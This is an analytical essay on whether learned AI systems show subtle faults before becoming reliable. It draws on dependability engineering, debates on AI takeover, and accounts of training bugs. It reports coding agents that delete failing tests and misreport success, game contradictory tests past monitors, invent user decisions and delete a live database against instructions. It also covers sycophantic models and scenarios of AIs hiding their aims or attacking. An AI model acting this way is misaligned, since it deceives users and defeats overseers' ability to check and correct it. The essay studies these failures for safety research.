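# Do advanced learning systems malfunction subtly before becoming reliable?

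## What the conjecture claims and the terms it needs

The conjecture is that advanced learned systems show subtle faults first and severe ones later, and become reliable only after people have found and fixed those faults. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data or rewards, not from rules that programmers wrote by hand. The best-known examples today are the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Early, subtle faults would give developers warnings they can act on, but if the conjecture is wrong, the worst faults may stay hidden until a system is powerful enough to do great harm.

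A small case from ordinary software work has most of the elements of the conjecture. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session with a coding agent, a language model that can read, edit and run the files of a software project on its own. The agent was asked to update the project's integration tests, short programs that check whether the parts of the software work together. One test kept failing, and the agent deleted it. In its reasoning, the working notes that a model writes before it answers, the agent recorded the deletion and added that "most of the core functionality remains intact". It left the deletion out of its summary for the user, which listed "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick and counted sixteen converted tests in the file from which the agent had just deleted one. The code compiled, the style checks passed, and no warning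 appeared.

### Three claims in one

The conjecture makes three claims, about order, visibility and correctability, and each can be true while the others are false.

The order claim is that faults precede reliability. On its own, this is close to a truism, since hardly any complicated machine has worked properly from its first day. It becomes a real prediction with the addition that slight faults appear before severe ones and a disaster does not come first.

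The visibility claim is that early faults will include warning shots and that someone will recognise them before a catastrophic fault. People who write about AI risk use the term "warning shot" for a harmful or alarming failure, short of catastrophe, that reveals a danger in time to act. In the deleted-test case, the fault came early and did little damage, as the order claim predicts, but a user who read only the summary would have learned nothing from it. Zhang's team at the research organisation Transluce found it because they had the full transcript and a tool for searching thousands of others like it.

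Correctability is the claim that developers can fix the faults they notice. *Dependency fabrication* is an example of a fault that was noticed but only partly fixed. Agents setting up software projects sometimes invented substitutes for missing components, and *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports that an explicit rule against this reduced the behaviour without stopping it. Some agents broke rules they had just quoted. The samples were small, and an instruction is about the weakest fix available, so this shows only that noticing a fault is not the same as fixing it.

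The spread between current models is more encouraging for correctability. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, from November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), reports that rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This range suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating, but it doesn't show whether they removed the fault or only made it rare in scenarios like these.

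Much practical safety work assumes both visibility and correctability. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described failures in its simulated environments as "early warning signs" that developers and auditors should measure, study and mitigate before they give agents more authority. That plan makes sense only if the simulations bring out the faults that matter and mitigation works. If visibility fails but correctability holds, developers will repair every fault they find but won't learn of the worst one until it causes a disaster. If a fault is visible but can't be corrected, the only choice left is whether to use the system anyway.

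### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build aircraft controls and telephone exchanges agreed long ago on terms for how systems go wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. A fault is active when it is producing an error and dormant until then, so a system can carry a fault for years without failing.

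In the deleted-test case, the failure happened when the user received a project with a test missing and a report that said otherwise. The error came a little earlier, when the project's files no longer included the test and the agent was treating the job as done. If the agent had restored the test before finishing, there would have been an error but no failure. The fault is whatever in the trained model makes it drop an obstacle and report success. It was dormant while the tests were easy to convert and became active when the agent met one it could not convert.

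The chain continues outside the agent. Avižienis and colleagues point out that the failure of one system is a fault for the system that depends on it. The user's project now lacks a check, so if somebody later breaks the feature that the deleted test covered, the test suite will still pass.

The words "adjudged or hypothesized" matter more for learned systems than they did for telephone exchanges. Nobody has seen the fault inside this agent, so observers have to infer it from the failure, and they may disagree. One might infer a weak grasp of the old test, and another a general tendency to prefer appearing successful. The second would be a motivational fault, which is a defect in what a system aims at rather than in its skill or knowledge.

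One more distinction in the taxonomy concerns signals. When a system detects that its service has gone wrong and warns the user, the failure is signalled; otherwise it is unsignalled. A silent fault, as the term is used here, is one that produces wrong results without a crash, a warning or any other obvious sign, so its failures are unsignalled. (Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for something else, a system that stops delivering any service at all.)

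### Subtle, rare and mild

"Subtle" in the conjecture tends to suggest "rare" and "mild" as well. A subtle fault is hard to notice even when it acts, a rare fault seldom acts, and a mild fault does little harm when it acts. None of these properties implies another.

Subtle faults can be common, at least under artificial conditions. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. A model could pass only by disobeying, so every pass counted as cheating. GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76% of the tasks in one set drawn from real software projects. Two other language models, asked to check transcripts from such projects for cheating, caught only between 42% and 65% of it. In one transcript that a monitor let through, the agent was supposed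 to stop a program from relying on outdated setting names. The altered test required an outdated name, so the agent gave that name priority and described this as "backward compatibility".

A rare fault can be damaging and obvious to users without any monitoring. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against explicit instructions. But rare faults are hard to find in advance. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most faults left in large, complex software are "elusive", meaning that they become active only under unusual combinations of internal state and outside requests, and engineers struggle to reproduce them.

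A failure's severity depends on its consequences. Avižienis and colleagues describe a scale that runs from minor failures, whose harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic failures, whose harm is orders of magnitude larger than that benefit. Here a severe failure is one that causes serious harm, or would have done so if nobody had contained it.

Researchers on AI agents sometimes grade severity differently. The rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts a session as severe if either the consequences are serious or the conduct is flagrant. In one of its worked examples, an agent asked a user sixteen questions through a broken tool, received sixteen empty replies, and wrote up a list of decisions the user had never made. The user objected and the change was easy to reverse, but the case counts as severe because the agent invented the record.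 In a milder example, the agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it could not see the page, but the user could check that at a glance.

Assessing the conjecture requires keeping the two grounds separate. A flagrant act with trivial consequences is the sort of early sign that the conjecture predicts, and anyone who classifies it as "severe" will conclude that severe failures have already begun. The deleted test is probably such an act. Its consequences were small, as far as can be seen from the session, but the contrast between the agent's notes and its summary is the kind of evidence that counts as flagrant under the rubric.

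### Reliability, capability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time or number of tasks under stated conditions. If an agent has a 99% chance of succeeding at each task, independently of the others, its reliability is 99% over one task but only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) over 100 tasks.

Reliability also depends on the conditions of use. Engineers call the mix of inputs and situations that a system encounters in real use its operating profile, and a system that is reliable under one profile can be useless under another. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 took shortcuts on 92% of one set of contradictory tasks under a loose prompt, but on 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. In real use, Zhang's team found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's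 own work. The models and tasks also differed, so the users' habits may explain only part of the gap.

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on a typical try. Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as independent of capability, and divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. A pocket calculator, for example, has little capability but is very reliable within its range. To measure how consistent outcomes are, they run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Everyday talk about reliable machines can hide this difference between consistency and success. An agent that deleted the awkward test on every run would be perfectly consistent. It would also be perfectly reliable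 if the standard were "all remaining tests pass", but its reliability on that task would be zero by the user's standard.

Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and they list it separately from reliability. A system can be safe but unreliable, like an agent that harms nobody but halts whenever it can't make sense of a test, or reliable but unsafe, like one that flawlessly carries out a dangerous order. Rabanser and colleagues include safety among their four dimensions but leave it out of their overall score, because an average would give too high a score to an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Even if the whole conjecture is true and learned systems eventually become reliable, showing that they are safe would take a separate argument.

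### Why there is no line of code to correct

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to be helpful. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more probable.

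In its simplest form the reinforcement step is

θ ← θ + η · *r* · ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)

where θ stands for the weights, *x* for the task, *y* for the attempt, π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model gives to that attempt, *r* for the reward and η for a small step size. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which to move the weights so that the attempt becomes more likely. What the designers want enters this formula only through the number *r*.

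According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers often train coding agents by taking a past problem from a public software project, rolling the code back to before the repair, and giving the agent a description of the problem. They then run hidden tests on the result to determine the reward, *r*. If the agent passes by deleting or altering tests, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers, *r* is as high as for a true repair and the weights change just as much. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal in a way its designers did not intend. We can't tell from the session whether the agent in the opening case learned its habit this way.

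A programmer can usually fix a conventional program by finding the few lines that cause the trouble and changing them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) explains that this fails for learned systems because their flow of control is in "inscrutable weights learned by gradient optimizers" rather than written instructions. The weights do not divide into modules with separate jobs, so the cause of an error is hard to locate, and short patches cannot make the system free of errors. If the agent deletes a test that will not convert, it does so because a very large number of weights jointly make that action likely, not because of a line of code with that instruction. The same weights also take part in everything the agent does well.

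Developers can still edit the software around the model line by line. Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, which stopped agents from tampering with them, but agents could still write code that detected a test and handled it as a special case. Avižienis and colleagues would call this fault tolerance rather than fault removal, because it prevents failures while the fault remains. The correctability claim is much easier to defend if fault tolerance counts as fixing.

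### Failure by what standard

Calling something a failure implies that the system should have done something else, but nobody has fully written down what learned systems should do. This problem predates machine learning. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what a system is meant to do rather than by its specification, because a system can meet its specification and still be unacceptable to its users. In that case, the specification itself contains the fault, and people may discover it only from the consequences. Avižienis and colleagues conclude that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

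For coding agents, a test suite usually stands in for the missing document. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents now write more code than any developer can review, so developers must rely on automated tests for oversight. It therefore splits each task into a written description, visible tests that try each feature alone, and held-out tests that combine the features as a real user would. An agent can pass the visible tests and still miss the goal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this gap in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of a set of real software issues. METR's reviewers then examined 15 of its contributions by hand and found that none could have been accepted by a project without changes.

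A gap in the specification makes failures hard to judge, and it can also cause them. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* cites a finding from EvilGenie, a benchmark for reward hacking, that agents cheated more on ambiguous tasks with defective checks or wrong expected answers.

Even the deleted test is open to dispute. The agent was removing an old feature from the project, and deleting tests that no longer apply is normal in such work, so a maintainer might have approved the deletion. No maintainer could have approved the report, however, because it described a conversion that had not taken place. The user's request did not mention honest reporting, and hardly any request does. Unwritten expectations of this kind make up most of the standard for judging a general-purpose system, but an estimate of its reliability can cover only the part of that standard that someone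 has turned into a check.

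## Why a faulty system might fail before it is dangerous

Faults could in principle appear in any order, so the conjecture needs a reason for expecting slight ones before severe ones. The usual reason comes from an argument against the fear that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, could take over the world. It runs as follows:

- Complex systems start out with many faults.
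- Faults damage a system's own functioning, so a badly flawed system is bad at anything difficult.
- Taking over the world, or causing a catastrophe on that scale, requires nearly faultless work in many domains where nobody has tested the system.
- So the first systems that go dangerously wrong will be too weak to succeed, and they will fail where people can see them.

Hardly anyone disputes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would have flaws, though people disagree about what those flaws would do. *The bullseye framework*, an essay by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, defends the expectation of flaws with the rule of thumb that if something is true of all complex software and of all humans and animals, we should expect it to be true of AGI unless we have very good evidence against it. All complex programs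 have bugs and all humans have mental flaws, so we should expect AGI to have flaws too.

### Too foolish to be unstoppable

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a gross fault would make a system weak. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard defended a proposal he had published five years earlier. Developers would train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more complex machines as their basic values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had used this as an example of technical failure in a draft book chapter, asking whether such a machine, given enough power, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard answered that the question rests on contradictory assumptions, because the machine would have to be intelligent enough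 to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a face.

In a message to Yudkowsky that June, Hibbard complained that trivial failures in a few primitive systems did not demonstrate a general problem. He pressed Yudkowsky to say whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or some other kind of failure. Most of the later debate has been about that question.

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, extended the objection to a family of scenarios. In the title scenario, a computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure, regardless of what they say. Loosemore thought that such stories depend on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which a machine that has reached a conclusion cannot consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong, even when its builders tell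 it so. Yet a superintelligent machine would know that its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities may be off, and that limited resources force it to cut its searches short. Loosemore argued that no coherent intelligence could tolerate believing itself fallible while acting as if it were infallible, and predicted that the machine would redesign itself to remove the contradiction.

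He also blamed designs in which the machine stores knowledge as explicit statements and calculates which action best serves an explicit goal. Nobody had built a system of this type with close to human abilities. He preferred a design in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, which he thought was how human minds work. The goals of such a system would be spread across all of it, so a single mistake could hardly make it pursue one goal fanatically. Large language models, with their billions of weights, are much closer to this design than to the first.

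If Hibbard and Loosemore are right, it follows almost immediately that a faulty system would fail before it became dangerous. A machine that misinterpreted its purpose so absurdly would misinterpret much else, and it would fail early and publicly.

Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard in *Magical Categories* (2008) that intelligence doesn't determine what a machine will count as a smile, because examples leave open how a category extends to cases that nobody included. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images and 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Any real collection of labelled photographs is compatible with a vast number of these classifications, including some that count a molecular smiley as a smile. A machine that had learned one of those could distinguish a smiley from a human face and still classify it as a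 smile, just as we can see that the Mona Lisa is paint and still say that she smiles.

Yudkowsky then supposed that Hibbard had succeeded in giving the machine his exact concept of a smile. Even then, the machine would appear to work correctly during development, because while it was weak it could produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it had advanced technology of its own, it could produce them by force. Dependability engineers would call the fault dormant until the machine had the power to act on it. The machine would not have to conceal anything for this to happen, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom later argued that a weak system with bad aims would also have a reason to hide them.

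Loosemore received a similar answer. According to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a contribution to a later online discussion of his paper, Yudkowsky's imagined machine understands that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but carries on because nobody programmed it to want what they want. It isn't certain of its conclusions and doesn't ignore the protests, and its behavior involves no contradiction. Loosemore's "doctrine of logical infallibility" can still be shorthand for a machine hardwired to carry out its plan regardless of what it understands about the plan's origin. Such a machine would be very badly designed, but it wouldn't have to be incoherent or weak.

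Loosemore's argument about checks is stronger. Builders could add code that compares the machine's goal with their stated intentions. Yudkowsky had objected that a machine meant to keep its programmers satisfied might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine instructed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. The answer depends on whether the builders correctly wrote that instruction and gave it control over the rest of the machine before the machine became too powerful to correct.

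The behaviour of current agents gives Yudkowsky's side some support. For example, the agents that fabricated missing components sometimes broke rules they had just quoted. None of these systems had the explicit goal statement that Loosemore blamed. The acts were minor, and we can't infer anything about lasting aims from them. Still, they make it hard to argue that a system competent enough to be useful will follow the instructions it understands.

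### What a fault damages

Critics of takeover scenarios also note that narrow AI, which does one kind of task, tends to crash, freeze or halt when it goes wrong. A self-driving car that can no longer drive itself stops or hits something. By contrast, the general AI in these scenarios has a faulty goal but works superbly in every other respect, so it can improve itself, deceive people and get around every limit its builders set.

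The builders of a machine that could overpower humanity would have to get its abilities right, as well as its goal. One ability it would need is preventing errors. Critics reason that if people can't prevent errors well, they won't manage to build such a machine, and if they can, they are unlikely to get only the goal wrong.

This reasoning wrongly treats "errors" as a single quantity. A spreadsheet whose arithmetic is wrong in the 20th binary digit gives wrong answers but runs as smoothly as a correct one, because the program doesn't depend on the answers being right. A thing can also be deadly without being good at preventing errors, as asteroids and volcanoes are. And fallible people have long made tools, such as spelling checkers, that catch particular kinds of error better than their makers do.

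A learned system could become more able while keeping a bad aim. Reinforcement learning works against faults that lower the score, such as a coding model's misunderstanding of a file format, but not against reward hacking, which scores as well as honest work. Developers can therefore get a very able system without having ensured that its aims are good.

A faulty AI would face a similar difficulty in debugging itself. Self-correcting software needs a component with the right test for correctness and control over the other components. Programmers can write such a test fairly easily for speed, but not for moral improvement. titotal doubts that self-correction would perfect even a machine's factual beliefs, because the flawed machine would be doing the correcting. A reasoner that starts out almost certain the earth is flat will respond to contrary evidence by believing in ever more elaborate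 conspiracies.

Probability theory supports this, but only for extreme errors. Suppose a reasoner starts with odds of a billion to one in favour of a flat earth, and each independent observation favours a round earth by a thousand to one. After three such observations, the odds are even. No evidence could change a belief held with complete certainty, but evidence corrects ordinary mistakes quite fast. A system that can experiment will probably lose many of its false beliefs about the world, but experiments give it no comparable reason to revise its aims.

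titotal's example of a mind with uneven flaws is the chess champion Bobby Fischer, whose wild conspiracy theories had no effect on his chess. Development removes the flaws that matter in a system's main domain and leaves the others, so titotal expects an AGI to be especially flawed at things it wasn't made for, such as conquering the planet. But Fischer is also a case of a gross flaw in a mind that performed at the highest level.

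The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly argues that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors do not by themselves rule out outstanding general intelligence. Excellent performance on one type of task also does not prove broad ability. Seeing an AI make a silly mistake therefore tells us rather little about what else it can do.

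### How much has to go right

The argument can survive without the claim that faults cripple the systems that have them, provided that catastrophe is difficult enough. It then depends on two thresholds. Above a certain level of ability, an AI could escape human control and attempt an attack on humanity, and at some higher level the attack would succeed. If the levels are far apart, developers should produce a great many systems that fall between them. titotal describes this as the "warning shot" regime, in which an AI wants to conquer the world but can't. (The essay uses the term for a defeated attack, which is narrower than the meaning given earlier.)

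titotal has several reasons for placing success very high. People control nearly all resources and can live and wage war without computers. During development they can inspect an AI and delete it whenever they like. Greater intelligence also doesn't remove the need for experiments. An exact solution of the Schrödinger equation, which governs the behaviour of electrons and atoms, would need more memory than there are atoms in the universe, even for a simulation of just a few atoms. Physicists use approximations and test them. No amount of cleverness lets anyone reliably guess a stranger's password at the first attempt from a log of their chats. A takeover plan would contain many steps of this sort. The AI would have to try things out, which takes time, produces mistakes and may attract attention. It would also have to work without relevant training data, since there are no records to learn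 from of anyone secretly running a conspiracy across the whole world.

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and that each succeeds or fails independently. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the plan has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰). If each has a 99% chance, the plan has an 82% chance. But an AI that can retry a failed step can raise its chance at that step from 90% to 99% with a second independent attempt. It therefore needs to be nearly faultless only where a single mistake would expose or ruin the plan.

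Nobody knows how many such steps there are. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, found that people concerned with AI safety have written a lot about what AGI is and when it will arrive, but little about the specific scenarios that lead to catastrophe. They often just assert that an AGI would take over, and point to advanced nanotechnology or repeated self-improvement. This somewhat helps the sceptics, because it is up to those who predict a workable plan to describe one. It also means that estimates of the difficulty, including titotal's, are mostly intuition.

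Takeover is an unusually demanding way to cause a disaster, and a failure can be severe without it. Replit's assistant deleted a live database, which required access but no strategy or secrecy. If people connect a faulty system to something dangerous, it can do serious harm without being very capable, and whether a mild failure comes first depends largely on what they connected it to first.

### How long the gap lasts

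Even a wide gap in ability may last only a short time. For example, AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go by the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, five months later. If AI goes from good to superhuman that quickly in the skills that matter for an attack, there may be few systems in between and little time to learn from them.

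Defenders of the argument reply that Go is a special case, because a program can play millions of games against itself at machine speed and the rules determine who has won. They think most tasks in a takeover would be more like driving. Self-driving cars took much longer than expected, partly because developers had to wait for rare events to occur in ordinary traffic. The comparison seems right for persuading officials or running factories. It is less convincing for writing software or breaking into computers, where a machine can often check at once whether an attempt has worked. An AI could therefore become excellent at the digital parts of an attack while it was still clumsy with people and physical equipment, in which case its visible mistakes would probably involve those people and equipment.

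Another objection is that the first version of an AGI may well be full of bugs, but developers will keep fixing it until it works well enough to be useful. By then it may also work well enough to be a threat. The earlier versions would have failed inside the company, where they would have looked like any other unfinished software.

Sceptics answer that developers debug only what they care about, so nobody is going to correct the geopolitical skills of an AI designed to make paperclips. That is true of paperclip machines, but companies want much more from AI. A reader named Erich, commenting on *The bullseye framework*, pointed out that developers may well train AGI in strategic planning, cybersecurity, engineering and running large organisations. Erich suggested that the skills needed to take control over humans overlap far more with those needed to run a multinational corporation than skill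 at chess does with sound beliefs about conspiracies. A generally capable system might also study an unfamiliar field on its own, as educated people do.

Commenters disagreed about how evenly such a system would improve. Erich expected its abilities to rise together, as almost all abilities did between the language models GPT-3 and GPT-4. Another commenter expected specialists to keep winning, much as no human is among the best at everything, and thought a rogue AI's strength relative to other AIs would matter more than its absolute level. titotal similarly imagines a world in which every rogue system faces a thousand equally powerful safe ones. The threshold for success would then rise along with the rogue systems' abilities, and they might never reach it. This scenario requires that people have already learned to make safe systems and can tell which ones are safe.

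*The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* takes a middle position. It argues that there are no strong reasons, from first principles, why an AI should overtake humans in engineering and in wisdom at exactly the same time. That is plausible, and it would leave some gap between the two milestones. The gap could last weeks or years, depending on how fast the slower skill caught up.

### Whether a weak system would act

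Even if the gap is wide and lasts for years, there will be no early attack to learn from unless some system in the gap makes one, and a system that understood its own weaknesses might not. Training across many domains rewards an accurate picture of the world, which could include the system's own shortcomings. An AI that had read every manual on backflips but never performed one would know that its first attempt was likely to fail. It could choose a plan without backflips, or get people to train it in backflips for some seemingly innocent reason. A sufficiently patient AI could put off every risky step until it had the necessary skill.

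Those who expect early failures reply that they doubt any plan against humanity could avoid such steps, because it would involve many unpredictable people. They also think that waiting is dangerous for the AI. titotal notes that a more powerful AI with different goals could appear at any time, and that two systems are enemies if each wants to turn the whole universe into something different. A system that expects a rival to overtake it soon, or its developers to rewrite its goals, may attack prematurely and alert everyone. This applies mainly to what titotal calls fanatical maximisers, systems that pursue a fixed goal to the utmost, and titotal doubts that training will produce many of them. An AI with looser aims would have less reason to rebel.

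Overconfidence could also lead a system to attack earlier. *Will an Overconfident AGI Mistakenly Expect to Conquer the World?* (2023) asks how selection effects would affect the first serious attempt at takeover. The systems that try first will tend to be those that most overrate their chances. In an invented example, 100 independently developed systems each have an actual 5% chance of success, and each will attack only if it believes its chance is better than even. If 2% of such systems misjudge themselves that badly, the probability that at least one attacks is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and any given attack has a 95% chance of failing. On these numbers, the world would very probably get a failed attack as a warning.

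However, this result depends on the systems judging independently. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they are likely to share the same misjudgement. If all 100 systems were copies that always judged alike, the probability of an attack would fall from 87% to 2%. A world with a few widely used models would therefore have fewer reckless outliers than one with the same number of independent systems.

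Another commenter on titotal's essay questioned whether a premature attack would help anyone. An AI might attack despite giving itself only a 10% chance of success, because it expects stronger AIs to stop it later. If those later AIs will also be hostile to humans, people are doomed unless they react extremely quickly, and if they will be friendly, people would have been safe without the warning. This argument overlooks the possibility that the warning changes which AIs people build next. In titotal's own example, a rogue AI kills ten million people before someone stops it, and then governments regulate, researchers get money and security improves. That example involves no subtle faults, so the order claim would hold only in the sense that a smaller disaster came before the worst one.

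titotal also tells a story with numbers, though not as a forecast. At the start, each AI able to conceive of world takeover has a one-in-a-million chance of being friendly and a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to conquer the world. Almost all are hostile and too weak, so even if only a small fraction rebel, the public learns of the danger. The chance of friendliness then rises to one in a thousand and later to one in two as research advances, while the chance of world-conquering ability stays at one in a billion because closer monitoring cancels out the extra computing power.

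The whole story depends on that constant. If it rose to one in a million while people were still learning from failed rebellions, and they built several million systems in that time, they should expect a few that could win. If ability rises across a whole generation of models at once, as it did with GPT-4, treating each system's chance of winning as independent understates the danger.

### The premise that carries the argument

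The case for expecting a faulty system to fail before it is dangerous rests mostly on the difficulty of causing a catastrophe. If conquering the world requires far more ability than attempting to, systems could try and fail whatever their faults are like. The number of faults establishes little, because a machine can have thousands of bugs and still do its main job well. Many defects of skill do cripple the systems that have them, but motivational faults, which are the ones that matter in the takeover stories, do not.

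A weak system would fail if it tried to take over, because takeover is difficult. But a system with that aim would only try early, and so fail visibly, if it were impatient, overconfident or unaware of its own limits. A defect of skill causes failures whenever the system meets an input it handles badly. The argument that faulty systems fail before they are dangerous is therefore strongest for ordinary incompetence. It is much weaker for a fault like the one in Yudkowsky's smile-maximising machine, which pleases everyone as long as that is its only way to get smiles.

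## How faults get into learned systems and pass unnoticed

Developers can learn from a weak system's failures only if somebody notices them. Many faults in learned systems begin with a human mistake in the training code, in the data and labels, or in the choice of what to reward. Others arise when a model learns the wrong rule from correct examples, or when the software that runs the finished model corrupts its output. Hardly any cause a crash. OpenAI and Anthropic have published frank accounts of several such faults, which provide some of the best evidence on how long faults last and who finds them.

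### Training code

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages of fiction in a happier tone. Hired labellers picked the best of four continuations, and a second network, the reward model, learned from their choices to give each continuation *y* of a passage *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). Reinforcement learning then maximised

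R(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / ρ(*y* | *x*)]

where π is the model in training, ρ is the original model and β is a positive number. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model's English. (Its average is β times the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) Without the penalty, the model soon writes gibberish that happens to score well.

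While tidying the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, R. That alone would have rewarded the model for abandoning ordinary English, and the output would have been nonsense. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for departing from ordinary English, so the penalty still worked as intended, and training in effect maximised −*r* − β log(π/ρ). The model kept writing natural English while training pushed it towards the lowest possible scores. The labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent.

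This fault would have been obvious to anyone who read a single sample, but the researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. The run was an experiment with no public users. No automatic check stopped it, and the usual sign of progress, a rise in the quantity that the algorithm maximises, would have appeared even with the sign reversed. Ziegler and colleagues suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that any labeller could halt a bad run.

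The bug also bears on the dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky, because the model kept its skill even though its aim was badly wrong. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". A later forum post, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, cites the episode as a reason to worry more about "worse than death" outcomes from a far more powerful system. GPT-2 could only write text, so it did no harm overnight. If a system could act while its developers slept, they might not have the same chance to read its output first.

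Other errors in training code leave no obvious trace in the output. Anthropic tries not to let the reward depend on a model's reasoning notes, because this could teach the model to hide its actual reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes an error that exposed those notes to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected two other Claude models. Redwood thinks that somebody who knew what to look for would probably have caught it by reading 100 random samples of what the reward function received. If 8% of samples show a fault, the chance that at least one of 100 shows it is 99.98% (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). But an earlier error of the same kind affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so 100 samples would have had less than a 1% chance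 of including one.

### Data and labels

Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise, using 60,000 comparisons by labellers. They told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The model learned to copy, taking 71% of its sentences straight from the text when it summarised Reddit posts and 98% when it summarised news articles.

Labellers, whose preferences were the standard measure of quality, chose the model's summaries over human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. The researchers thought the human summaries were better. OpenAI suspected that labellers were saving time with a simple rule, "if the summary copies, then select it". Copying whole sentences from an article usually keeps a summary accurate, but the labellers were rewarding something other than the quality the researchers had wanted.

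People usually check such a model by comparing its output with the alternatives. That check can't reveal the labellers' bad habits if the same labellers do the comparing, which is why Ziegler and colleagues call the practice "perilous". They discovered the copying because they measured it separately and read the summaries themselves.

Careless labelling is also hard to distinguish from honest disagreement. When two of the researchers chose the best of four texts, they agreed only about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. A researcher and a hired labeller agreed between 38% and 46% of the time. Because even people trying to do the job well disagreed so much, the team often detected a drop in label quality only after the training run was over.

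### The reward signal

A learned system can go wrong even with correct code and careful labels if its developers reward the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, and the updated model was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

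OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and the company's internal signals had made the problem clear. That night, engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI didn't say how many people had used the faulty model, but it reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in its first statement, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

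In that first statement, which a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces in part, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller account describes several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

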